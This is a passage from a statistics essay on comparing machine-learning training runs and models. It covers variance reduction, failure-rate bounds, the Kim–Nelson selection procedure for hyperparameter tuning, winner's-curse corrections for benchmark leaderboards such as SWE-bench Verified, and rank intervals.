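where Y is the final accuracy, X is the validation loss a third of the way through training and θ is now a regression coefficient. If X and Y have a correlation of ρ and the expected value of X is known, the best θ reduces the variance by ρ². Huang fitted each model separately, since a joint fit could remove part of the real difference between two models that train differently.

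With 50 runs of each model, the adjustment narrowed the intervals for the difference in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. Running each model about ten more times would give the same reduction as the largest of these. With ten runs of each model, the adjustment widened the intervals in every comparison, because estimating θ added more noise than the adjustment removed.

Choosing the statistic afterwards was riskier. The logs contained between 672 and 1,719 candidates. When Huang picked the one most closely correlated with final accuracy, the adjustment increased the variance for six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the best case it reduced the variance by 34%, which would make 50 runs about as precise as 76 without the adjustment. Every combination had some statistic that would have helped, but the one with the strongest correlation was often correlated only by chance.

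Even the modest gains are doubtful, because Huang reports the unadjusted difference between the averages and changes only its standard error. A narrower interval around the same estimate will contain the true difference less often. In a test on two random halves of the same model's runs, the adjusted method wrongly found a difference 5.2% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%, but 7.1% of the time for one model.

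Using X helps only if the developer knows its expected value more precisely than the completed runs can estimate it. Simulation analysts call such an X a control variate, and Goldsman's version assumes that they know its mean. A developer could estimate that mean from extra runs stopped a third of the way through, each using a third of the compute of a full run.

### When the target is a failure rate

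A recipe with a high average score can still fail on some runs. This matters to a company that retrains a model for each customer, because each customer receives a single run. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) proposes "recipe cards", which state how many runs of a recipe fell below a required score and give an upper limit on its failure rate.

The simplest case is a series of runs without a failure. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with confidence 1 − α that the rate is below f, the developer needs

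n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − f).

To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, a developer needs 22 runs without a failure. Showing that it is below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59, and below 1% with 99% confidence takes 459. Five clean runs show only that the rate is below 37%, with 90% confidence. The formula does not require knowing σ or assuming a normal distribution, but the developer must fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them.

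A good recipe can easily miss this standard, since one that fails in 5% of runs has only a 32% chance of completing 22 runs without a failure. If some runs fail, the developer can still calculate an exact binomial upper limit on the failure rate. Three failures in 59 runs give an upper limit of 11% at 90% confidence, slightly above a 10% target.

Choi and colleagues ran each of 36 fine-tuning recipes for detecting false statements by language models 59 times, and counted a run as a failure if its balanced accuracy was below 0.70. Twenty-seven recipes averaged at least 0.70, but 15 of them failed in more than one run in ten. One recipe averaged 0.884, although 12 of its runs failed and most of the others scored about 0.97. Another recipe never failed in 59 runs on question answering, but failed in 20 of 29 runs when they retrained it on dialogue.

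Comparing two failure rates takes many more runs than checking one against a limit. A developer needs about 150 runs of each recipe to have a 95% probability of correct selection (PCS) when one recipe fails in 5% of runs and the other in 10%.

### Where the largest savings are

The ten-recipe comparison with σ = 5 and δ = 2 required 740 runs. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. The figures for early elimination use Paulson's procedure with λ = 1 and assume the scores follow their average paths.

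| Change | Total runs |
|---|---|
| None | 740 |
| Raise δ from 2 to 4 points | 190 |
| Share seeds, with a correlation of 0.5 | 370 |
| Eliminate early, all rivals 2 points behind the best | about 430 |
| Eliminate early, each recipe 2 points worse than the one before | about 190 |
| Compare five recipes instead of ten | 295 |

Raising δ gives the largest and most certain saving, but the developer must accept losing up to 4 points. The saving from shared seeds depends on a correlation that may be close to zero, and early elimination works best when many recipes are clearly inferior. Dropping five recipes before the comparison saves more than half of the runs, because fewer recipes need runs and h is smaller. If she also sets δ = 4 and the seed correlation is 0.5, the total falls to 40 runs, but the guarantee covers only the five recipes she kept.

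## A worked case: tuning classifiers with the Kim–Nelson procedure

Ramamohan and colleagues (*Journal of Simulation*, 2024) used KN to choose hyperparameters for machine-learning models. They treated training plus validation as a simulation. A hyperparameter setting corresponds to a factory layout, one round of training and testing is a simulation run, and the accuracy is the run's noisy output.

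The main example used 569 breast-cancer records. Each replication shuffled the records, split them into training and validation parts, trained the model on the first and measured its accuracy on the second. A setting's true mean is therefore its average accuracy over random splits of these records.

One of the models was a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between two classes of examples. Its kernel determines whether the boundary is flat or curved. The hyperparameter C sets the penalty for misclassifying training examples, and gamma controls how closely a curved boundary can follow individual examples. Ramamohan and colleagues compared 200 combinations of kernel, C and gamma, with α = 0.05, a first stage of n₀ = 10 splits and δ = 10 percentage points. KN stopped after 2,001 evaluations and selected a combination with 96.8% accuracy.

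They also tuned a small neural network with 600 possible settings. This took 9,871 evaluations over 195 iterations, and the chosen setting had an accuracy of 93.4%. If the first stage again evaluated each setting on ten splits, it used 6,000 of those evaluations, and an average of about 20 settings remained in each iteration after that.

### The comparison with other tuning methods

Ramamohan and colleagues compared KN with two standard methods, random search and the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), on a space of 90 settings. TPE is a form of Bayesian optimisation that models which settings have scored well so far and which have scored badly, then tries new ones that resemble the first group more than the second. KN consistently found better settings than either method, but the researchers ran each method only once per budget, so we can't tell how much of the difference was luck.

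KN should do well because it averages several scores for each setting, whereas tuning tools commonly evaluate each setting once and keep the highest score, which may be a lucky one. But evaluating every setting ten times and picking the highest average would have the same advantage, so the result is better evidence for repeating evaluations than for KN's elimination rule.

KN also has to evaluate every setting, so Ramamohan and colleagues recommend it only for small spaces. For larger ones they tested the stochastic ruler, which moves to a neighbouring setting if that setting passes a series of random comparisons. In each comparison, a fresh score for the neighbour must exceed a number drawn at random from the range of possible scores. If that range is 50% to 100%, a setting with a true mean of 96% passes ten comparisons in a row 43% of the time, and one with a mean of 90% does so 11% of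 the time. The method does not have to visit every setting, but it is guaranteed to find the best one only in the limit, as the number of search steps goes to infinity.

The study was a first demonstration of KN for this purpose, although dropping weak settings partway through resampling was not new. *Futility Analysis in the Cross-Validation of Machine Learning Models* (2014) adapted the idea from clinical trials that stop early when a treatment has little chance of success. In its simulations, one version chose the same setting as the full procedure 81.9% of the time, and the largest speed-up was about 33-fold. That percentage measures agreement with the full procedure, which can itself pick the wrong setting, so it is not a PCS. KN has a theorem about the PCS, and the rest of this section examines what it guarantees in the breast-cancer example.

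### A 10-point lead in a fine grid

KN's guarantee requires the best setting to lead every other by at least δ. If the chosen SVM setting was the best and its true mean was close to 96.8%, the other 199 settings would all need true means below about 87%. This is very unlikely in a fine grid, because neighbouring values of C usually produce similar classifiers.

The grid also contained exact copies. Half of the settings used a linear kernel, combining ten values of C with ten of gamma. But gamma has no effect on a linear kernel, according to the documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.SVC*, so these 100 settings were ten classifiers entered ten times each. If one of them was the best, its lead over the runner-up was exactly zero, because the runner-up was a copy of it.

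Copies can also prevent KN from finishing. If every setting is tested on the same splits, the ten copies of a linear classifier get identical scores. KN eliminates a setting only when its average is lower than another's, so no copy can eliminate another. Since KN did finish, either the winner had a curved boundary, the copies were tested on different splits, or the program had a way to break ties.

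The neural network's grid may have had the same problem. In scikit-learn's *MLPClassifier*, the learning-rate schedule affects training only with the SGD optimiser. If the study used this class, its 300 settings with the Adam optimiser were really 150 distinct settings, each included twice.

A guarantee on the probability of good selection (PGS) would cover near-ties and copies, but nobody has proved one for KN. Such a guarantee would also be very weak with δ = 10 points, because if the best setting had a true mean of 97%, any setting above 87% would count as good.

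### What KN does when δ is 10 points

KN's margin W, the lead one setting needs to eliminate another, depends on S, the standard deviation of the differences between their scores. With 200 settings and n₀ = 10, KN's constant h² is about 39.7, so W is zero after ten splits if S is less than about half of δ, or 5 points in this study.

The difference between good settings on these data probably varies much less than that from split to split. If the validation part holds a fifth of the records, or 114, an accuracy near 97% has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and using the same splits for both settings should reduce it further. The calculations below use S = 2.

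With W at zero, KN immediately eliminates every good setting except the one with the highest average. Poor settings may have more variable scores, but their averages are usually too low for them to survive. This is consistent with the reported total of 2,001 evaluations, of which the first stage takes 2,000. In effect, KN tested every setting on ten splits and picked the one with the highest average.

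The reliability of that choice depends on how far apart the settings really are. The average of ten differences has a standard error of 2/√10 ≈ 0.63 points. If the best setting really led by 10 points, its lead would be about 16 standard errors, and the chance of another setting having a higher average would be practically zero, far below the 5% that the 95% guarantee permits. If two settings were half a point apart, the worse one would have the higher average 21% of the time, well above 5%.

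Ramamohan and colleagues could have given a stronger guarantee with the same number of evaluations by choosing a smaller δ. With S = 2, W is zero for any δ above about 4 points, so KN would have made the same decisions with δ = 4. The developer has to choose δ before seeing the scores, but she could have estimated S in advance from the size of the validation part, as above.

Bechhofer's rule would have led to the same choice here, and it does have a PGS guarantee. For 200 settings, his constant h is about 3.2. If S were known to be 2 points for every pair, the pick would be within 3.2 × 0.63 ≈ 2 points of the best with 95% probability. This guarantee is more useful for the SVM than KN's at δ = 10, although it relies on an assumed noise level.

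The neural network behaved differently. With 600 settings, h² is about 53. At a δ of 10 points, two settings with different averages can both survive for 195 iterations only if S is at least about 19 points. An S that large would suggest that some settings trained successfully on some splits but failed on others, in which case KN's assumption of normal scores would not hold.

Ramamohan and colleagues print the formula for KN's constant η without the minus sign in the exponent, so anyone reproducing these calculations should use the formula in Hong and colleagues. Without that sign, η is negative and W is always zero, so KN would stop after the first stage unless the top averages were exactly equal. The neural network's 195 iterations suggest that the program used the correct formula.

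### What a δ of 1 point would have cost

Ramamohan and colleagues also varied δ and found that the number of evaluations rises as δ falls. The table shows the estimated increase for the SVM, with 200 settings, n₀ = 10, α = 0.05 and S = 2 for every pair. The estimates in the third column hold if the scores follow their average paths.

| δ (points) | Margin W after ten splits | Splits needed to eliminate a rival 1 point behind | Most splits for any setting | Most evaluations in total |
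|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 20 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 53 | 159 | 31,800 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 127 | 635 | 127,000 |

At δ = 1, the maximum is about 16 times what the study used. KN would reach it only if no setting dropped out before the end. Suppose that 100 settings are more than 8 points behind the best, 60 are 2 points behind and 39 are half a point behind. The first group would typically drop out after the first stage, the second after 32 splits and the third after 80. KN would then use about 6,100 evaluations in total.

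If one evaluation takes a second, 6,100 take less than two hours and 31,800 take about nine. A δ of 1 point was therefore probably practical for an SVM on 569 records. For a model that takes an hour to train, 31,800 evaluations would take more than three and a half years on one machine.

The estimates are sensitive to S because the maximum number of splits is proportional to S². At δ = 1, the maximum falls to about 8,000 evaluations with S = 1 and rises to about 71,000 with S = 3.

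Removing the copies would reduce the number of evaluations without changing which classifiers are available. That leaves ten linear classifiers and 100 others, so k falls from 200 to 110 and h² from 39.7 to 33.6. The first stage then takes 1,100 evaluations instead of 2,000, and the maximum number of evaluations at δ = 1 falls from 31,800 to about 14,700. A developer can remove the copies before the first evaluation by checking whether each hyperparameter has any effect given the values of the others.

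### Reshuffled records and new patients

KN requires the scores from different replications to be independent, but the reshuffled datasets overlap heavily. If each reshuffle puts 114 of the 569 records in the validation part and the other 455 in the training part, two reshuffles have about 23 validation records and 364 training records in common on average.

Ramamohan and colleagues argue that the scores still count as independent because they are exchangeable. Each replication shuffles the records afresh, which makes the scores exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable sequence that could continue forever behaves like independent draws from one distribution, once some shared unknown is held fixed.

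Here the shared unknown is the set of 569 records. Once it is fixed, overlapping splits still give independent results, just as two poker hands can contain the same cards and still be independent if the dealer shuffles the whole deck before each one. This justifies using KN on reshuffled data, as long as the aim is to find the setting with the highest average accuracy over all possible splits of these records.

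A doctor would want to know which setting is most accurate for new patients, but if the sample of 569 patients happens to favour one setting, reshuffling the data more times cannot correct for that.

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose two settings disagree on 5% of patients, meaning that one classifies the patient correctly and the other does not. This is about the rate that gives S = 2 with 114 validation records. Even if endless reshuffles revealed their average accuracies on the 569 records exactly, the difference between them would still have a standard error of

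√(0.05/569) ≈ 0.94 points

as an estimate for similar patients. If one setting were truly better by half a point, the other would do better on about 30% of possible sets of 569 patients. With a true lead of 1 point, this would happen 14% of the time. The calculation leaves out the effect of training on a different sample, which would add to the error.

With 200 settings, the best would need to lead by about 3.2 × 0.94 ≈ 3 points for these records to identify it with 95% probability. The 31,800 evaluations KN might need at δ = 1 would therefore detect differences on the 569 records that are too small to show reliably which setting is best for new patients. To choose reliably among 200 settings when the best leads by 1 point, the developer would need records from about 5,100 patients, and more if the model is meant for hospitals whose patients differ from these.

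## The winner's inflated score and the uncertainty of ranks

In the breast-cancer example, KN in effect tested 200 SVM settings on ten splits each and picked the one with the highest average. Even if it picked the best setting, that average is probably higher than the setting's true mean, because a setting is more likely to finish first when the splits happen to suit it. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have most overestimated the prize's value.

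The bias affects correct picks too. In the first example, A and B had true means of 80.5 and 80.0, a standard deviation of 1 point and three runs each. The winner's three-run score exceeds its true mean by 0.27 points on average. This excess averages 0.5 points when B wins and about 0.2 points when A, the correct pick, wins.

### How large the bias is

Suppose k configurations all have the same true mean μ, and their averages are independent and normal. The average of configuration i is then μ + (σ/√n)Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is a standard normal variable. The highest average exceeds μ by (σ/√n) times the largest of the Zᵢ, so the expected bias is

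c_k × σ/√n, where c_k = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_k)].

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for business decisions. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the first paper's values of c_k, which rise from 0.56 for two options to 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. For a hundred options, c_k is about 2.5.

If ten independent models all have a true pass rate of 80% on a benchmark of 500 tasks, σ is 0.4 and each score's standard error is 1.79 points. The winner's score is 1.54 × 1.79 ≈ 2.75 points too high on average. An ordinary 95% interval around a model's score contains the true pass rate 95% of the time if the developer named the model in advance, but only 78% of the time for the winner.

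The bias is smaller when the models succeed and fail on the same tasks. An easy set of tasks then raises all the scores together without favoring any model, and this shared error averages to zero across task sets. If every pair of models disagrees on a fraction d of tasks, the bias is c_k√(d/(2n)). Independent models with a pass rate of 80% disagree on 32% of tasks. If they disagree on only 10%, the bias falls from 2.75 points to about 1.5.

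If each score is unbiased, the winner's curse (the winner's score minus its true mean) is never negative on average. Ben-Haim gives a short proof. The winner's score is at least as high as the truly best configuration's score, and the winner's true mean is no higher than the best configuration's. The winner's score minus its true mean is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best configuration, which averages zero because that configuration's score is unbiased.

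The table covers three options with equally spaced true means. Larger gaps between the means reduce the bias, but more slowly than they reduce the risk of a wrong pick. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures in a correction to their paper. A simulation error in the original had made the bias look much smaller.

| Gap between neighbours (standard errors) | Probability of correct selection | Average bias (standard errors) |
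|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

### Fresh data and its price

The simplest remedy is to run the chosen configuration again and report only the new scores. Their noise did not affect the choice, so their average is unbiased. Averaging them with an equal number of old scores would bring back half the bias.

The new runs must resample everything that could have favoured the winner by chance, so changing only the seeds is not enough if the choice of tasks also favoured it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) adds that when scores contain different systematic errors, selection also favours errors that raise the score. New tasks do not remove such an error if the same judge model marks them.

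Rescoring the winner on new training runs often takes little extra compute. After a comparison of ten configurations with 47 runs each, another 47 runs of the winner increase the total by 10%. New test tasks are harder to get because someone has to write them. A developer without new tasks can choose the winner on one half of the benchmark and score it on the other. But using 250 tasks for each purpose instead of 500 makes the smallest gap that the benchmark can detect about 40% larger and raises the standard error of the winner's score from 1.8 points to 2.5.

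Splitting is worthwhile only when the models are close. If the ten independent models are equally good, the root-mean-square error of the winner's score, which combines bias and noise, is 2.9 points without splitting and 2.5 with it. If one model is far ahead, the error is 1.8 points without splitting and 2.5 with it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the same pattern in simulations. Corrections helped when models were nearly tied, although aggressive ones could push the estimate too low, and the raw score was often more accurate when there was a clear winner.

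Smith and Winkler recommend combining each score with a prior estimate instead. If the true means of comparable models are normally distributed around m with standard deviation τ, and s is the standard error of a score, the adjusted score is

m + (τ²/(τ² + s²)) × (score − m).

With m = 80, τ = 2 and s = 1.8, a leader's score of 84 shrinks to 82.2. If the prior is right, the adjusted score has no winner's curse. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst may have no good way to find the prior.

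### Estimating the bias by resampling

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the bias from the leaderboard's own results. They start from the bootstrap, which imitates a new benchmark by drawing tasks at random, with replacement, from the existing one. Each drawn task includes every model's result, so models that tend to fail on the same tasks still do. For each redrawn benchmark, they calculate how far the top model's score exceeds that same model's score on the full benchmark. The average excess is their estimate of the winner's curse.

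The ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, fails when models are tied. Suppose two equally good models happen to score 80% and 78%. The bootstrap treats the 2-point gap as real, so the first model wins most of the redrawn benchmarks even without a lucky draw, and the estimate of the bias in the winner's score is too small.

Xu and colleagues therefore draw only m of the N tasks. Luck matters more on a smaller benchmark, so an accidental gap has less influence on which model wins. They then scale the result back to the full benchmark:

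estimated bias = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the m drawn tasks − its score on all N tasks).

The method uses m = N^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. For two exactly tied models, a normal approximation shows that the ordinary bootstrap recovers 71% of the bias on average, and that drawing 268 tasks recovers 81%. A smaller m would recover more of the bias but would also obscure real differences between models. In one of the paper's simulations, two models were 10 points apart and the true bias was only 0.01 points. The method subtracted 0.18 points on average with m = 268 and 0.82 points with m = 41.

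Their proof assumes that the models fall into tiers, with every model in a tier having the same true mean, and that the gaps between tiers stay fixed as the number of tasks grows. It also assumes a fixed set of models and independent tasks. Under these assumptions, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the error left after the correction shrinks faster. Xu and colleagues call the tiers an idealisation, because different models may have slightly different true means.

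Intermediate gaps are the difficult case. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) proves that this kind of resampling correctly estimates how likely each rank is if every gap is either much larger than 1/√m or much smaller than 1/√N. With m = 268 tasks, N = 500 tasks and pass rates near 79%, these limits are roughly 2.5 and 1.8 points, so a 2-point gap meets neither condition.

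### SWE-bench Verified and 13 other benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software issues from 12 code repositories. Xu and colleagues analyzed its leaderboard as of 27 February 2026, when it had 173 entries, each combining a language model with software that lets it work as an agent. Two entries, both using Claude 4.5 Opus, tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction lowers both scores by 0.9 points to 78.3%. The 0.9 points is the average of the corrections for first place (1.12 points) and second place.

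The leaders' positions were also uncertain. The two leaders finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redrawn benchmarks, and the third-placed entry did so in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each entry an interval that covers the middle 80% of its ranks. For both leaders, this interval runs from 1 to 6. To form tiers, they go down the leaderboard and add entries as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. The top tier contains 13 entries, whose intervals all include sixth place.

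The size of that tier depends heavily on the method. The tier grows to 29 entries if the intervals cover 99% of the ranks instead of 80%. It shrinks to four if the resampling treats issues from the same repository as a cluster, which hardly changes the correction for first place.

The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. This comparison is only a rough guide to whether the new record-holders were better. The correction applies to one entry's score in 2026, whereas each increase is the difference between two entries' scores, and the previous record-holder's score was probably inflated too.

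Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point in seven. Several models shared the top tier in 12 of the benchmarks. The snapshots date from August 2024 to April 2026, and the table shows five of these snapshots.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Leader's score | Corrected score | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
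| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random 200 times, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the leader's scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points, which the correction reduced to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 to 0.18 points. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, it fell only from 7.8 to 3.2 points, and on Tau2's airline tasks the correction overshot by 1.6 points. These errors are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks.

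They also simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew the true means.

| Correction of the winner's score | Remaining bias (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinking towards a prior estimated from all the models | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

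The half-split correction measures how much the leader's score drops on average from one half of the tasks to the other, scales that drop to the full benchmark and subtracts it from the leader's score. All the tasks can therefore still be used to choose the leader. Shrinking probably did little because the 173 models differ widely in ability, which makes the prior too wide for the closely matched models at the top. Even the most accurate correction reduced the root-mean-square error by only about a fifth, because it cannot remove the ordinary noise in a score.

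A larger benchmark reduces both the bias and the noise. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected bias in the first-place score to 0.5 points, and about 63,000 to reduce it to 0.1 points.

The correction accounts only for randomness in which tasks the benchmark includes. It uses one set of recorded answers, so it leaves out variation between reruns. It also doesn't account for leaked test questions, selective reporting or developers who tune their models to the benchmark.

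### Reporting a subset

Unlike a corrected score, Gupta's subset shows which other configurations might be the best. In *Optimality of Subset Selection Procedures for Ranking Means of Three Normal Populations*, Gupta and Miescke describe the classical aim as making the subset as small as possible on average while still meeting its guarantee of containing the best.

With n runs of each configuration and a known σ, the rule keeps configuration i if

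Ȳᵢ ≥ highest average − hσ√(2/n),

where h is the constant from Bechhofer's procedure. The rule drops the best configuration only if some rival's average is higher by more than hσ√(2/n). This is most likely when all the true means are equal, and h is the value that makes the probability exactly α in that case. The subset therefore contains the best configuration with probability at least 1 − α for every arrangement of means, and the developer doesn't need to choose a δ.

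With ten configurations, three runs each and σ = 1, the developer keeps every configuration within about 2 points of the leader. With 47 runs each and σ = 2, she keeps every configuration within 1 point. If all ten are identical, the subset contains 9.5 of them on average, so she can see that the data cannot separate them.

The subset can stay large even when one configuration is clearly best. If the best leads all nine rivals by exactly 1 point, 47 runs of each configuration are enough to pick it with 95% probability, but each rival still has almost an even chance of staying in the subset, which therefore contains between five and six configurations on average.

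### Rank intervals

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, July 2026) uses tests between pairs of models to derive the possible ranks of every model on a leaderboard. A model's true rank is one plus the number of models that are better. If the tests show that, of 15 models, two are better than model A and nine are worse, A's rank is between 3 and 6.

These intervals are correct as long as none of the tests wrongly declares one model better than another. With 15 models there are 210 tests, one in each direction for every pair, so Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction. Each test produces a p-value, which is low when the observed lead would be surprising if the model were not better. Holm's correction compares the lowest p-value with α/210, the next lowest with α/209 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The probability of any false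 declaration is then at most α, so all 15 intervals contain the true ranks together with probability at least 1 − α, a property called simultaneous coverage.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses simultaneous intervals to certify a shortlist. If the worst rank in a model's interval is 5 or better, the model belongs in the top five at the stated confidence. Leaderboards that add results over time need a further adjustment for repeated checking, which *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) provides. The 80% intervals of Xu and colleagues have no simultaneous guarantee, because they only summarise how the ranks vary between redrawn benchmarks.

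The choice of what to treat as one observation matters as much as the correction. Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Every model had a single possible rank when they treated all 570,000 combinations as separate observations, and also when they averaged over the questions and treated the 100 prompts as the observations. When they treated the 57 subjects as the observations, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. Using only 57 of the prompts did not produce similar overlaps, so the smaller number of subjects does not explain the difference.

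Within a single subject, the same scores gave wider intervals with questions as the unit than with prompts, although there were 100 of each. With prompts as the unit, the ranking applies to new wordings of the same questions, so a developer who expects new questions needs the wider intervals. For virology, those intervals hardly separated the models.

A difference can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore repeated the tests with an indifference margin of two percentage points, counting a model as better only if the data showed a lead larger than that. With this margin, the rank intervals overlapped for every choice of unit, including the two that had given each model a single rank without it.

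### Why the winner needs a simultaneous interval

A developer who cares about only one model can use a marginal interval, which is narrower and contains that model's true rank with probability at least 1 − α. It corrects only for the 28 tests that involve the model. But she has to choose the model before she sees the results.

Suppose each of 20 closely matched models has a 2% chance of being so lucky that its interval places it too high. An analyst who chooses a model before seeing the results faces a 2% risk of this error. If she instead looks up the interval of whichever model came first, she faces nearly the combined risk of all 20, because a model that lucky will usually finish first. The combined risk is about 33% if the models' luck is independent. Simultaneous intervals avoid this problem because they are all correct together with the stated probability, so the guarantee covers whichever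 one she looks up.

This affects how to read rankings that change with the type of prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, published in March, used a dataset of about 140,000 human comparisons of language models' answers and ranked ten of the models. They gave each model i a strength θᵢ(x) that depends on the prompt's categories x, such as mathematics or code. The probability that people prefer model j to model i is then

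e^θⱼ(x) / (e^θⱼ(x) + e^θᵢ(x)).

The table shows the estimated ranks of four of the models on single-category prompts, with marginal 95% intervals in brackets. "Specificity" is the dataset's label for prompts with specific requests.

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Problem solving | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) | 3 (1–8) | 3 (2–9) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–7) | 9 (6–10) | 1 (1–1) |
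| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–7) | 2 (1–8) | 10 (6–10) |
| Amazon Nova | 10 (9–10) | 9 (7–10) | 8 (1–10) | 8 (2–10) |

A single overall ranking would hide these differences. For problem solving, most of the order is unresolved, and even Amazon Nova, in eighth place, could be first. Avelar Menendez and colleagues highlight Grok-4 on specificity, where its interval contains only first place. But with ten models and ten categories of prompt there are 100 intervals, and on average as many as five could be wrong. Grok-4's is the only one that contains first place alone, and a reader who picks it out for that reason can't have 95% confidence in it. Their method also produces intervals that hold simultaneously for all the models in one category, but a reader who searches the ten categories for a winner would need intervals that hold simultaneously across all the categories too.

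## When a selection supports the claim that one model is better

Suppose a developer compares A and B with a 95% selection procedure. The procedure picks A, and she now wants to publish the claim that A is better than B. The claim follows only with five premises:

1. The guarantee covers the true gap between A and B.
2. She redrew everything over which she wants to generalise.
3. She counted every candidate that she tried.
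4. She fixed the candidates before she saw the data.
5. She tuned A and B equally.

### Why a claim needs more runs than a choice

If A and B are equally good, a selection procedure still selects one of them every time, whereas a significance test at the 5% level must find no significant difference in 95% of such cases.

Hong and colleagues state the difference precisely by writing selection as a set of hypothesis tests, one for each configuration. With an indifference zone, the null hypothesis for configuration A is that it is at least δ worse than the best rival, and the alternative is that it is more than δ better than every rival. A tie belongs to neither hypothesis, so the procedure need not limit any error when A is tied with the best rival. An ordinary test includes the tie in its null hypothesis, so it limits how often the developer may reject that hypothesis when there is a tie.

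In the earlier example, where the standard deviation between seeds was 5 points and the true gap was 2 points, a PCS of 95% took 34 runs of each configuration and a two-sided 5% test with 80% power took 99. After 34 runs of each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 1.21 points, so a significant result requires a lead of about 2.4 points, which is more than the true gap. The developer would pick the better configuration 95% of the time but get a significant result only 38% of the time. With 99 runs of each, she would pick the better one 99.8% of the time.

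A developer who only has to deploy one model can justify the smaller experiment. If A and B are equally good, she loses nothing by picking either, and she will never claim that one is better, so she doesn't need extra runs to guard against a false claim. With 34 runs of each model, her average loss is at most about 0.2 points, whatever the true gap is. This reasoning assumes that A and B are equally convenient to use. If A is slower or requires new software, she should choose it only if its lead is large enough to justify the inconvenience.

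### A guarantee that depends on the true gap

The 95% guarantee applies only if the better configuration leads by at least δ, so citing it as evidence of such a lead is circular.

She can make a weaker claim without that assumption. If her procedure guarantees a good selection, she can say with 95% confidence that B is less than δ better than A. Gupta's subset rule allows a stronger claim when it leaves only one configuration. With 34 runs each, it drops B if A leads by more than 2 points, and she can then say with 95% confidence that B is no better than A.

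That still allows for a tie. When two configurations are identical, one of them leads by more than 2 points about 10% of the time. The two-sided test reduces this to 5% by requiring a lead of 2.4 points. The sequential procedure of Fan and colleagues also selects a winner in about 10% of exact ties at α = 0.05, and setting α to 0.025 would reduce this to about 5%.

### What the developer redrew

In the earlier example with 500 fixed test questions, the PCS was 95% for those questions but only 74% for new questions of the same kind. The developer can either narrow the claim to the benchmark or collect more questions. Verma mentions an evaluation in which the ranking changed when he increased the number of samples from 36 to 500.

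Claims about methods are broader still, because they usually cover datasets that nobody has tried yet. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots, simulated bodies or video games from recorded behaviour. They trained 162,864 models on 114 datasets. An algorithm called ACT came first overall on the 57 datasets with continuous controls, such as the force on a joint.

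They then drew random subsets of those datasets to imitate smaller benchmarks. A different algorithm came first on both of their summary measures in 25% of the subsets with ten datasets and in 15% of those with twenty. They also searched 8,000 such subsets and found benchmarks of 10 to 12 datasets on which ACT, DT or BCQ came first. Running more seeds on any one of these benchmarks would only have made that benchmark's winner more certain.

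The algorithms' rankings also depended on the source of the recordings. Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by whether the behaviour came from people, scripted controllers, trained agents or a mixture, and ranked the algorithms in each group. Agreement between the groups' rankings averaged about 0.17, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. A developer who has tested two algorithms only on recordings from trained agents therefore has little basis for saying which one learns better from recordings of people.

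### Candidates that the report leaves out

Suppose the developer tried 20 versions of A, kept the one with the highest average and compared it with B using the same scores. If she reports a comparison of two configurations, her error rates are wrong, because she compared 21.

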